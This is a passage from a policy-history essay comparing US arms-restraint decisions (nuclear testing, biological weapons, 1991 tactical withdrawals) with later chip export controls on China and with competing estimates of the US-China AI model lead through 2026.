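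The CIA had predicted this kind of ending in 1957, when it estimated that the Soviet Union would probably denounce a moratorium openly rather than cheat if it badly needed to test and ran a reasonable risk of being caught. The Joint Chiefs' forecast was less accurate. Twining had written in August 1958 that any suspension would in practice be permanent because world opinion would make an escape clause useless, but the United States resumed underground tests on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the Soviet Union, and atmospheric tests the following April. The chiefs had been thinking of a secret Soviet violation, however, and an open one made it much easier for the United States to respond.

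The Soviet Union had prepared its tests while negotiations continued, which did lasting damage to the case for a moratorium. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under President Kennedy, said he was willing to freeze weapons technology where it stood in both countries. He worried most that the Soviet Union could spend several more years preparing and then test again, according to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. A freeze works only if both countries keep the ability to resume testing quickly or both lose it. American officials feared that their laboratories would decline during a long halt while the Soviet Union kept its laboratories working.

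### The 1963 treaty and its price

In 1959 Killian had suggested getting round the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere and allowing them underground. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, did roughly that. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them without inspectors on Soviet soil.

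American officials no longer claimed a lead in every class of warhead. The Joint Chiefs told the Senate that the Soviet Union was ahead in weapons of tens of megatons, which it had tested in 1961 and 1962, and that the United States was ahead in smaller ones. McNamara argued that the treaty would prolong American superiority overall, because it still allowed underground testing, with which the United States had more experience. His argument was the same as the one made in 1958, except that the United States could now keep testing.

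The Joint Chiefs thought the treaty had military disadvantages and supported it on four conditions, known as the safeguards:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests;
- well-funded weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists;
- the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly;
- better means of detecting Soviet violations.

Kennedy accepted the safeguards, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The first condition had a large effect. The United States had conducted about 130 underground tests by the end of 1963 and conducted about 680 more before it stopped in 1992, not counting joint tests with Britain. It tested about 24 times a year from 1951 to 1958. From 1964 to 1968 it tested about 46 times a year, while the Soviet Union tested about 15 times a year.

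Under the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced fallout. But the treaty did little to slow American weapons development, and the underground programme produced the warheads for the MIRVs that the two countries later failed to ban. The Joint Chiefs, who had opposed a testing halt in 1958 because they wanted a complete range of weapons, accepted a limit in 1963 that still let them pursue that range.

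### Nixon and biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. By the late 1960s it had stocks of several agents and had run large field trials over the Pacific, which suggested that an aircraft could infect people across a wide area. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons and limited American research to defence. The Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

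Officials made no serious claim about the size of the American lead. Intelligence on the Soviet programme was thin, and Nixon did not make his decision to renounce biological weapons conditional on what the Soviet Union did. He explained publicly that the weapons had unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying in private that the United States would never use germs, and that if anyone used them against Americans, "we'll nuke 'em".

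The nuclear deterrent made the biological one unnecessary. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the government on arms control, also argued that biological weapons might one day give poor states a cheap means of mass destruction, so the United States had little to gain from showing that they worked. On this view, the danger came partly from American research, because other countries could copy it.

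The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a biological option, but the programme was a small part of the defence budget and few officers depended on it. Secretary of Defense Laird had himself asked for the policy review. Critics at home and abroad also objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the deaths of thousands of sheep near a chemical weapons test site in Utah in 1968 added to the pressure.

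The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States learned much more about the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted it had existed.

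American restraint therefore failed as an example. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped. The United States may have encouraged this suspicion. Garthoff has argued that American intelligence fed the Soviet Union false reports of a continuing secret programme, hoping the Soviets would waste money on a response.

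Nixon had relied on nuclear weapons, not Soviet good faith, to deter a biological attack, so the Soviet violation did not make his decision a mistake by his own reasoning. But the violation did show how little the United States could verify, since it could not distinguish a weapons plant from a vaccine factory by satellite.

### The withdrawals of autumn 1991

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed within three days, but it raised the question of who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Thousands of the smaller ones, such as artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, were spread across republics that were about to become independent. Many were portable, which made them more tempting to steal than an ICBM in its silo.

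On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them all, more than 2,000 warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, take its strategic bombers off alert and cancel several missile programmes. Bush asked the Soviet Union to respond but did not make most of these steps depend on its answer, because the last strategic arms treaty had taken nine years to negotiate and he did not expect to have that long.

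Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, to remove tactical weapons from ships, and to take bombers and 503 ICBMs off alert. He also announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, and by May 1992 Russia had brought the tactical weapons back from the other republics.

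The United States was not ahead in the tactical nuclear weapons it gave up. Outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile ranged from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000, well above the American number. The weapons had lost most of their purpose, though a leader who counted only these warheads would have had to call the gap dangerous. NATO had kept them to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, had dissolved in July 1991. After German reunification, many of the shorter-range weapons could have reached only allies or new democracies.

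Another difference from 1958 was that bureaucratic interest within the military favoured restraint. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already proposed getting rid of nuclear artillery, though he had met resistance in the Pentagon. Many naval officers disliked carrying nuclear weapons, which took up space and made foreign port visits difficult.

Neither side could inspect what the other had done. American officials later complained that Russia had not destroyed all the warheads it had promised to destroy, and Russia still has more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States. Even so, the withdrawals moved thousands of warheads into fewer and safer places within a few months, which was what Bush had most wanted from the Soviet side.

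### What explains the restraint

| | Nuclear testing, 1958–63 | Biological weapons, 1969 | Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead claimed | Ahead in nearly all warhead weights in 1958, but behind at the highest yields by 1963 | None | None in these weapons; the Soviet stockpile was larger |
| Value to the owner | High | Low for a nuclear power | Low once the Warsaw Pact had gone |
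| Substitute | None during the moratorium; underground tests after 1963 | Nuclear weapons | Strategic forces, air-delivered bombs and conventional weapons |
| Means of checking the rival | Good in the atmosphere, poor for small underground tests | Almost none | No inspections |
| What the rival then did | Ended the moratorium in 1961, then stopped atmospheric tests under the treaty | Signed a ban and secretly expanded its programme | Matched most of the steps, but probably kept some warheads |

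A secure lead in the weapon itself explains little about why the leading state held back in these cases. Only the testing debate involved a clear lead, and even there the lead did not settle the argument. The best evidence that it mattered is Killian's contrasting advice on warheads and missiles. Eisenhower also said during the later negotiations that he would do nothing that put the United States at a relative disadvantage (*Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*). A lead seems to have made a halt acceptable to him without being his reason for it.

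The low value of the weapon better explains 1969 and 1991, since the United States gave up entirely only the weapons it could do without. It does not fit the moratorium, when the services badly wanted new warheads, but it helps explain why the moratorium was temporary and why the treaty that replaced it allowed so much testing.

Cost mattered less in these cases than it had in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The biological programme was cheap, and underground tests cost more than atmospheric ones. Cancelling missile programmes in 1991 did save money, but destroying old artillery shells saved little, and the timing was a response to the coup in Moscow rather than to the budget.

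Fear of losing control was strongest in 1991, when the weapons were mostly Soviet. It also mattered in 1969, because an epidemic started by a biological weapon might spread back to the country that used it. Fallout from nuclear tests was a milder version of the same problem, since it reached neutral countries and the testing country's own citizens. In each case, part of the harm would occur even if the United States stayed ahead, so a larger lead would not have prevented it.

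Dulles, Nixon and Bush could all risk giving something up because the United States could still destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation. That ability probably mattered more than any other condition, and a defender of the secure-lead argument could call it a lead broader than any one weapon. But by 1969 the Soviet Union could also do terrible damage to the United States, and by 1991 the two strategic arsenals were close to equal. All three men relied on a force that was sufficient whether or not the Soviet Union caught up, rather than on a margin over it.

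## The required American lead in computer chips, from the 1990s to 2026

American officials have also set a required lead over China in computer chips, and used it to decide what companies could sell there. For years they measured the lead in generations of manufacturing technology, but in 2022 they began to ask for the largest lead they could get. They never offered to slow the American chip industry once it was far enough ahead.

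### Turning a margin into a technical line

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the American system for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its officers cannot measure "two generations ahead" by inspecting a machine, so the government has to translate that lead into a specification an engineer can test. For chipmaking equipment, the specification was feature size, the width of the smallest parts the equipment can make, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The industry counts each standard reduction, such as from 0.35 to 0.25 micron, as a new generation.

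If the leading edge is 0.13 micron and the required margin is two generations, China is allowed to buy equipment that makes features of 0.25 micron or larger. When the industry reaches its next generation, officials can lower the limit to 0.18 micron to keep the margin at two. If they leave it at 0.25, the margin grows by a generation even if no one decided to increase it. Around 2000, the industry advanced two generations every three to four years, so a limit left unchanged for six years would have added three or four generations to the margin.

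### The sliding scale

The moving line became known as the sliding scale. *Export Controls* (2002), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, found that American practice was to keep China at least two generations behind the commercial state of the art. Two senior officials had described the practice to the auditors, but no regulation mentioned it. The Commerce, Defense and State departments denied that it was policy, although Commerce wrote in its own comments that it limited certain exports to two generations behind.

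By then China was closer than that. The table's last column is based on each generation shrinking features by about 28 per cent, as the three most recent ones had.

| Year | Smallest American feature (microns) | Smallest Chinese feature (microns) | Approximate gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1994–95 | 0.35 | 3 | 6 to 7 |
| 1997 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 3 to 4 |
| 1999 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 2 |
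| 2001–02 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 1 |

Between 1997 and 2000, the government denied only 0.4 per cent, by value, of the equipment licences it reviewed. American officials in China had gone five years without checking how buyers used the equipment. Refusals achieved little because other countries sold similar machines. When Commerce stopped the New Jersey company Emcore from supplying a Chinese institute in 1998, the institute bought from a German firm.

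GAO asked the agencies to work out what margin they needed, since none had studied the combined effect of these exports on American security. It did not recommend the two-generation margin. In 2008 GAO found that China was still one generation behind. So for at least six years, the United States accepted a smaller lead than its officials said they wanted. The leaders in the earlier cases more often asked for a larger lead than they had.

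### The commission's two generations

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created, urged the United States to "stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries" in microelectronics. Its co-chair, Robert Work, thought the country already led China by two generations in advanced hardware, which would be the minimum the commission called for.

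Work worried that the lead depended on factories in Taiwan. In remarks that WestExec reproduces, he said the United States was "110 miles away" from falling two generations behind, because China might absorb the island. The commission therefore wanted more domestic chip factories. This was a reasonable use of a numerical margin, since officials could meet the standard and still ask what might cause them to lose the lead.

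### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the sliding scale on 16 September 2022. In his *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, used the same phrase in 2026.

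Under the old standard, an official could measure the lead and find that it was large enough. Under Sullivan's, M in the restraint rule becomes the largest lead the United States could attain, so the actual lead, A − E, can never exceed it. The word "possible" sets a limit, but that limit depends on what further controls would cost and whether allies would cooperate, not on how far behind China is. The Joint Chiefs took a similar view of nuclear testing in 1958, when they asked for a complete range of weapons regardless of the Soviet position.

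Sullivan raised the required lead because he thought the technology mattered more and China's intentions were worse. He did not say how large the existing lead was or claim that it had shrunk. A government can change how much safety it wants without exaggerating the threat, so raising the requirement is not threat inflation by itself. But better intelligence about Chinese factories could not have brought the requirement back down.

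### The case for the new standard and the objections

Sullivan called computing a "force multiplier", meaning that progress in it speeds up progress in many other fields, including weapons. He described China as a competitor determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit. He also said sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and he cited this as evidence that export controls could weaken an adversary over time.

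Schneider and Zhang (2022), in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, interviewed Wolf, a former BIS official whose law firm represented many of the affected companies, about the change. He explained that controls since the Cold War had covered goods with an identifiable military use, such as chips hardened against radiation. The new controls applied several steps earlier, to the general computing power a country needs to design modern weapons. He thought they responded directly to China's policy of using civilian technology to modernise its armed forces. He also said that the overwhelming majority of uses for the controlled goods were commercial.

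The history of the sliding scale partly supports Sullivan. A two-generation target had produced a one-generation lead, so a government that needed two generations had reason to aim higher. But that would justify a target of three or four generations rather than a target with no number.

Critics object that such a standard gives officials no reason to stop adding restrictions. The Biden administration said it was strictly controlling only a limited set of technologies, a "small yard" with a high fence. Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, argue that Sullivan's phrase describes the policy better, and that the administration never clearly defined either national security or which technologies were critical. They conclude that the measures did extend the American lead, at very high cost, but that the evidence is too patchy to show whether they made the country safer.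 Triolo, in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, also describes a set of controlled technologies that has kept growing. He is a partner at a consultancy that advises on China, so his firm has an interest in the subject.

Calls for more controls have continued even where China is clearly struggling. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes its most advanced chips at 40 to 50 per cent above the cost of its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, and that as few as 20 per cent of them work. SMIC has to make these chips on older machines because it cannot buy the best ones. AEI nevertheless calls this workaround an urgent security problem and wants tighter controls on equipment, because China might one day use this method to make AI chips in large numbers.

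China has also retaliated. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists Chinese restrictions on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, as well as antitrust action against American chip companies. In July 2025 BIS dropped new licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume magnet exports.

It is harder to judge whether the controls made China more determined to become self-sufficient. They gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, but in 2014, eight years before Sullivan's speech, the Chinese government had already set out to build a world-leading chip industry.

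### How the thresholds moved

BIS issued its first rules under the new standard in October 2022. An AI chip needed a licence if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The score multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. For chip factories, BIS drew the line for logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Because these limits were fixed, the margin would grow as American chips improved.

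Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had a chip just over both limits, the A100. For China, it made a version called the A800, which was just as fast at calculation but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

In October 2023 BIS removed the data-exchange test. A chip now required a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored 1,600 or more and packed its performance into a small enough area. Some other chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800 also came under control. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored slightly under 2,400. The score did not count memory speed, and the H20 had fast memory, which is especially useful for running a finished AI model rather than training one.

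| Nvidia chip | Performance score, from published specifications | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | Allowed until spring 2025, then licensed from August 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Licensed case by case from January 2026 |

In December 2024 BIS imposed controls on the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips and added another 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, one aim of all these rules was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing to most of the world. It also covered the weights, or learned parameters, of unpublished AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration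 announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 from the spring of 2025, then approved sales in August on the condition that the government receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that China was getting only Nvidia's "4th best" chip. This was close to the sliding scale again, since he judged the sale by how far the chip was behind the best one. Other supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

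Opponents replied that the H20 would fill a gap that Chinese manufacturers could not. Former officials also objected to trading a security control for revenue, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Chinese regulators then raised security concerns about the chip.

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026, allowing case-by-case approval for chips scoring below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 threshold. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the number sent to American customers, an independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through. Jeffrey Kessler,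 the head of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, so by late 2026 selling it to China was within the commission's 2021 margin. When Trump approved the sales, however, Rubin was not yet on the market, and the H200 was only one generation behind Blackwell, the best chip a customer could buy. Nvidia also wanted to sell Blackwell to China, but the administration never agreed.

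Few H200s reached the Chinese mainland. In July 2026, Li (2026) described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips arrived in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not let them into the mainland.

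Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Washington had reduced the lead it required, but China's wish to depend less on American technology now limited the trade more than American rules did.

### Policy in late 2026

In the same week, the administration tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. These companies had been able to rent controlled chips in data centres outside China, and BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives a Chinese-owned company access to chips with a combined score of more than 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about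 750 H200s. A Chinese company that had received 10,000 H200s under licence therefore owned about 13 times as much computing power as it could rent without one.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. China promised countermeasures but did not specify them.

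At the start of December 2026, the government would consider selling China a chip more than three times its 2023 threshold, but restricted Chinese companies from renting the same chip abroad. Neither Sullivan's standard nor a two-generation margin explains both decisions. Commercial pressure and trade negotiations explain the willingness to sell better than a new judgement that the American lead was secure.

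### Who gained from each standard

The sliding scale suited American equipment makers, whose exports to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. They still complained about it because foreign competitors faced fewer limits. Along with its goal, the commission proposed $35 billion in federal support for chip research and manufacturing. The Semiconductor Industry Association applauded the proposal in *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021), and Congress provided about $52 billion in 2022.

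Sullivan's standard hurt Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the restrictions had cut its share of the Chinese market nearly in half. The standard helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which faced less competition at home. American AI companies also stood to gain, because the restrictions left their Chinese rivals with fewer good chips and reduced the competition for Nvidia's output.

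Nvidia could expect more sales if the country decided it needed a smaller lead, whereas the American Air Force, during the missile gap, could expect a larger budget if the country decided it needed a larger one. Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. By November 2026 Nvidia had less need of sales to China. Huang had left the company, and his interim successor, Colette Kress, told investors that the new limits on data centres would not reduce Nvidia's revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips.

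## Estimates of the American lead over China in AI, 2025–2026

The United States restricts chip sales to China largely to stay ahead in AI, but people who study AI models disagree about how far ahead it is. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman said the lead was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask. Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how many chips Chinese companies can use, but much of it comes from measuring the lead in different ways.

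### Months between comparable models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each model's results on many benchmark tests into one score. For each day since 2023, it calculates how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese one, counting scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months up to December 2025. The gap was never shorter than four months and peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4.

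Small differences in score can change the estimated lag by months. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3, just below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April. That shortfall put China about eight months behind in mid-December. If Epoch had treated scores within two points as equal, the lag would have been about five months, counted from the release of xAI's Grok 4 in July. Epoch's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max, 139.8 to 153.2, was wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December.

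In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 emphasizes that this method looks backward. It shows how long ago the United States was where China is now, but a government may care more about how long China will take to reach today's American level. These periods are equal only if both countries improve at the same speed. If Chinese companies were six months behind and improved half as fast as American ones, they would need about a year to reach that level.

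In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models had been open-weight, so China's lag may have shortened too. But the average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out roughly eight months apart. Because the best models improve in jumps, the same gap in points can correspond to very different lengths of time.

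### The 2.7 per cent gap

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was rated 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of the lower rating.

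That percentage means little, because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave the models' relative strength unchanged but reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent. The difference in points is more informative. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the chance that the stronger model wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference. With 39 points, voters would prefer Claude about 56 times in 100. This is a narrow lead, but many voters ask ordinary questions, and their votes may not reveal differences in skills such as finding flaws in software.

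The gap has certainly narrowed since May 2023, when it was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks. But those were differences in test scores, so subtracting 2.7 from them would not show how much China has gained. News reports have made the trend harder to follow. Scientific American reported from an earlier edition of the AI Index that the American lead in model quality had disappeared. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) then reported from the 2026 edition that the lead had nearly disappeared.

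The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives a very different impression of the gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best public American model in late 2026 scored 65 on the index and the best Chinese model scored 47, or 28 per cent less. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered the Chinese models' standing slightly. The research programme SPAR (2026) compared three measures and found that the gap varied almost fivefold between them.

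### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, reported in the spring of 2026 that V4, the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the best American models. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that DeepSeek itself had put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months".

CAISI included tests with unpublished questions, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on them. This may explain why CAISI found a longer lag, but outsiders cannot repeat those tests. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* pointed out that the American government could be accused of finding American models best on tests that only it can run.

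CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls chip exports. The Air Force had a similar conflict of interest over Soviet bombers in the 1950s, but it is less clear which estimate would serve the Commerce Department's interest. A long Chinese lag would suggest that its export controls were working, while a short one would support calls for tighter controls.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a somewhat shorter lag. NDTV reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the lag at six to ten months. Its study covered only cyber tasks, so it does not show whether Chinese models were catching up as fast in other fields.

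### Estimates from computing power

Another approach estimates the lead from computing power. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones. IFP concluded from past growth in model capabilities with computing power that this advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets China recover about 6.5 of those months.

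If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, IFP's figures imply a lead of

13 × log(R) / log(16) months,

where R is the American advantage in computing power. Each doubling then adds 3.25 months. The answer depends on which computing power analysts count:

| What is counted | American advantage | Lead implied by the formula, before distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Top AI companies, including computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad | 16 times | 13 months |
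| Access by each country's AI sector, if the United States tightens its controls | 11 times | 11 months |
| New AI computing power supplied to each country from 2022 to June 2026 | just over 7 times | 9 months |

The second figure comes from a study cited in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), and the third from Epoch data reported in the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The American advantage would look even smaller if measured by the number of chips alone. China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips in that period but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average.

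How much lead time an advantage in computing power provides is even less certain. IFP's figures imply that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of 14 to 29 months.

IFP estimates the American lead at 6.5 months after subtracting the effect of distillation, close to Epoch's average of seven. But IFP based its analysis on Epoch's index, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two estimates share the same scores and any errors in them. ChinaTalk also describes the evidence on distillation as scarce.

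### What the estimates leave out

Some of the things that analysts cannot observe make the published lead look too small, and others make it look too large.

| Hidden quantity | Likely effect on the published lead |
|---|---|
| American models not yet released | Too small |
| Chinese models not yet released | Too large |
| Training on benchmark questions | Too small if Chinese companies do it more, too large if American companies do |
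| Distillation | About right for what Chinese models can do now, but too small for what China could do alone |
| Smuggled chips, and rented ones that analysts miss | Too large in estimates based on computing power |

American companies often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to its estimate of the American lead for this reason. That adjustment may become less reliable, since Anthropic says Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary. Outsiders can test a proprietary model only if the company has released it to customers.

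There is less evidence that exaggerated test scores favour China. SPAR found that companies' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent results, but the difference between American and Chinese companies was not statistically significant. This comparison does not directly measure training on benchmark questions.

Distillation helps because a model trained on a stronger model's answers picks up skills that were expensive to develop. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, published by Hindustan Times, describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan, of the Centre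 for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation.

These figures do not show how much the Chinese companies gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of three distillation campaigns that Anthropic had disclosed earlier "very mixed". Chinese companies also benefit from following the United States in ways unrelated to distillation. ChinaTalk notes that a company that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less and learn which research ideas worked.

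Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in real use, which would make the American lead look smaller than it is. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that such models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

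CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists smuggling and remote access to foreign hardware among the ways Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power. If these sources gave them twice as much computing power as IFP counted, the American advantage would fall from 16 times to eight, but the implied lead would fall only from 13 months to just under ten. Tests of finished models don't require a count of chips, because they measure what a model can do regardless of the hardware its developer used.

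### Claims that China had caught up

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that competed with OpenAI's o1, then among the best available. DeepSeek said training cost only $6 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The following week Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a record for an American company, and many commentators concluded that China had caught up.

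R1 was close to the frontier. According to Heffernan, it trailed the top American model by only five Arena points in February, a gap at which voters would have been almost evenly split between the two. It scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, well above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the previous October (134.1) but slightly below o3-mini (141.0), a small model that OpenAI released 11 days after R1. But it was a mistake to expect China to stay level or move ahead. By December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

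Similar claims followed when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena's text leaderboard and cost 40 per cent less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that Moonshot claimed its model was comparable to the best American ones. But Heffernan reports that a joint American and British government assessment found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

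K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. Axios was right that K3 had come close on some measures, but its headline overstated the evidence.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3, which it released in August, scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified these scores when Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* discussed them. Tom's Hardware cites a later Epoch report that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

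### The comparison with the missile gap

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has compared the AI competition with the bomber and missile gaps. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, describes the missile gap as a better parallel than Sputnik to the reaction to DeepSeek. It reasons that the result would depend on production and wide use as well as invention, and that American leaders had lacked accurate data on Soviet missiles for years. The report adds that Chinese advances, "whether real or speculative", were probably helping to attract money to American AI research.

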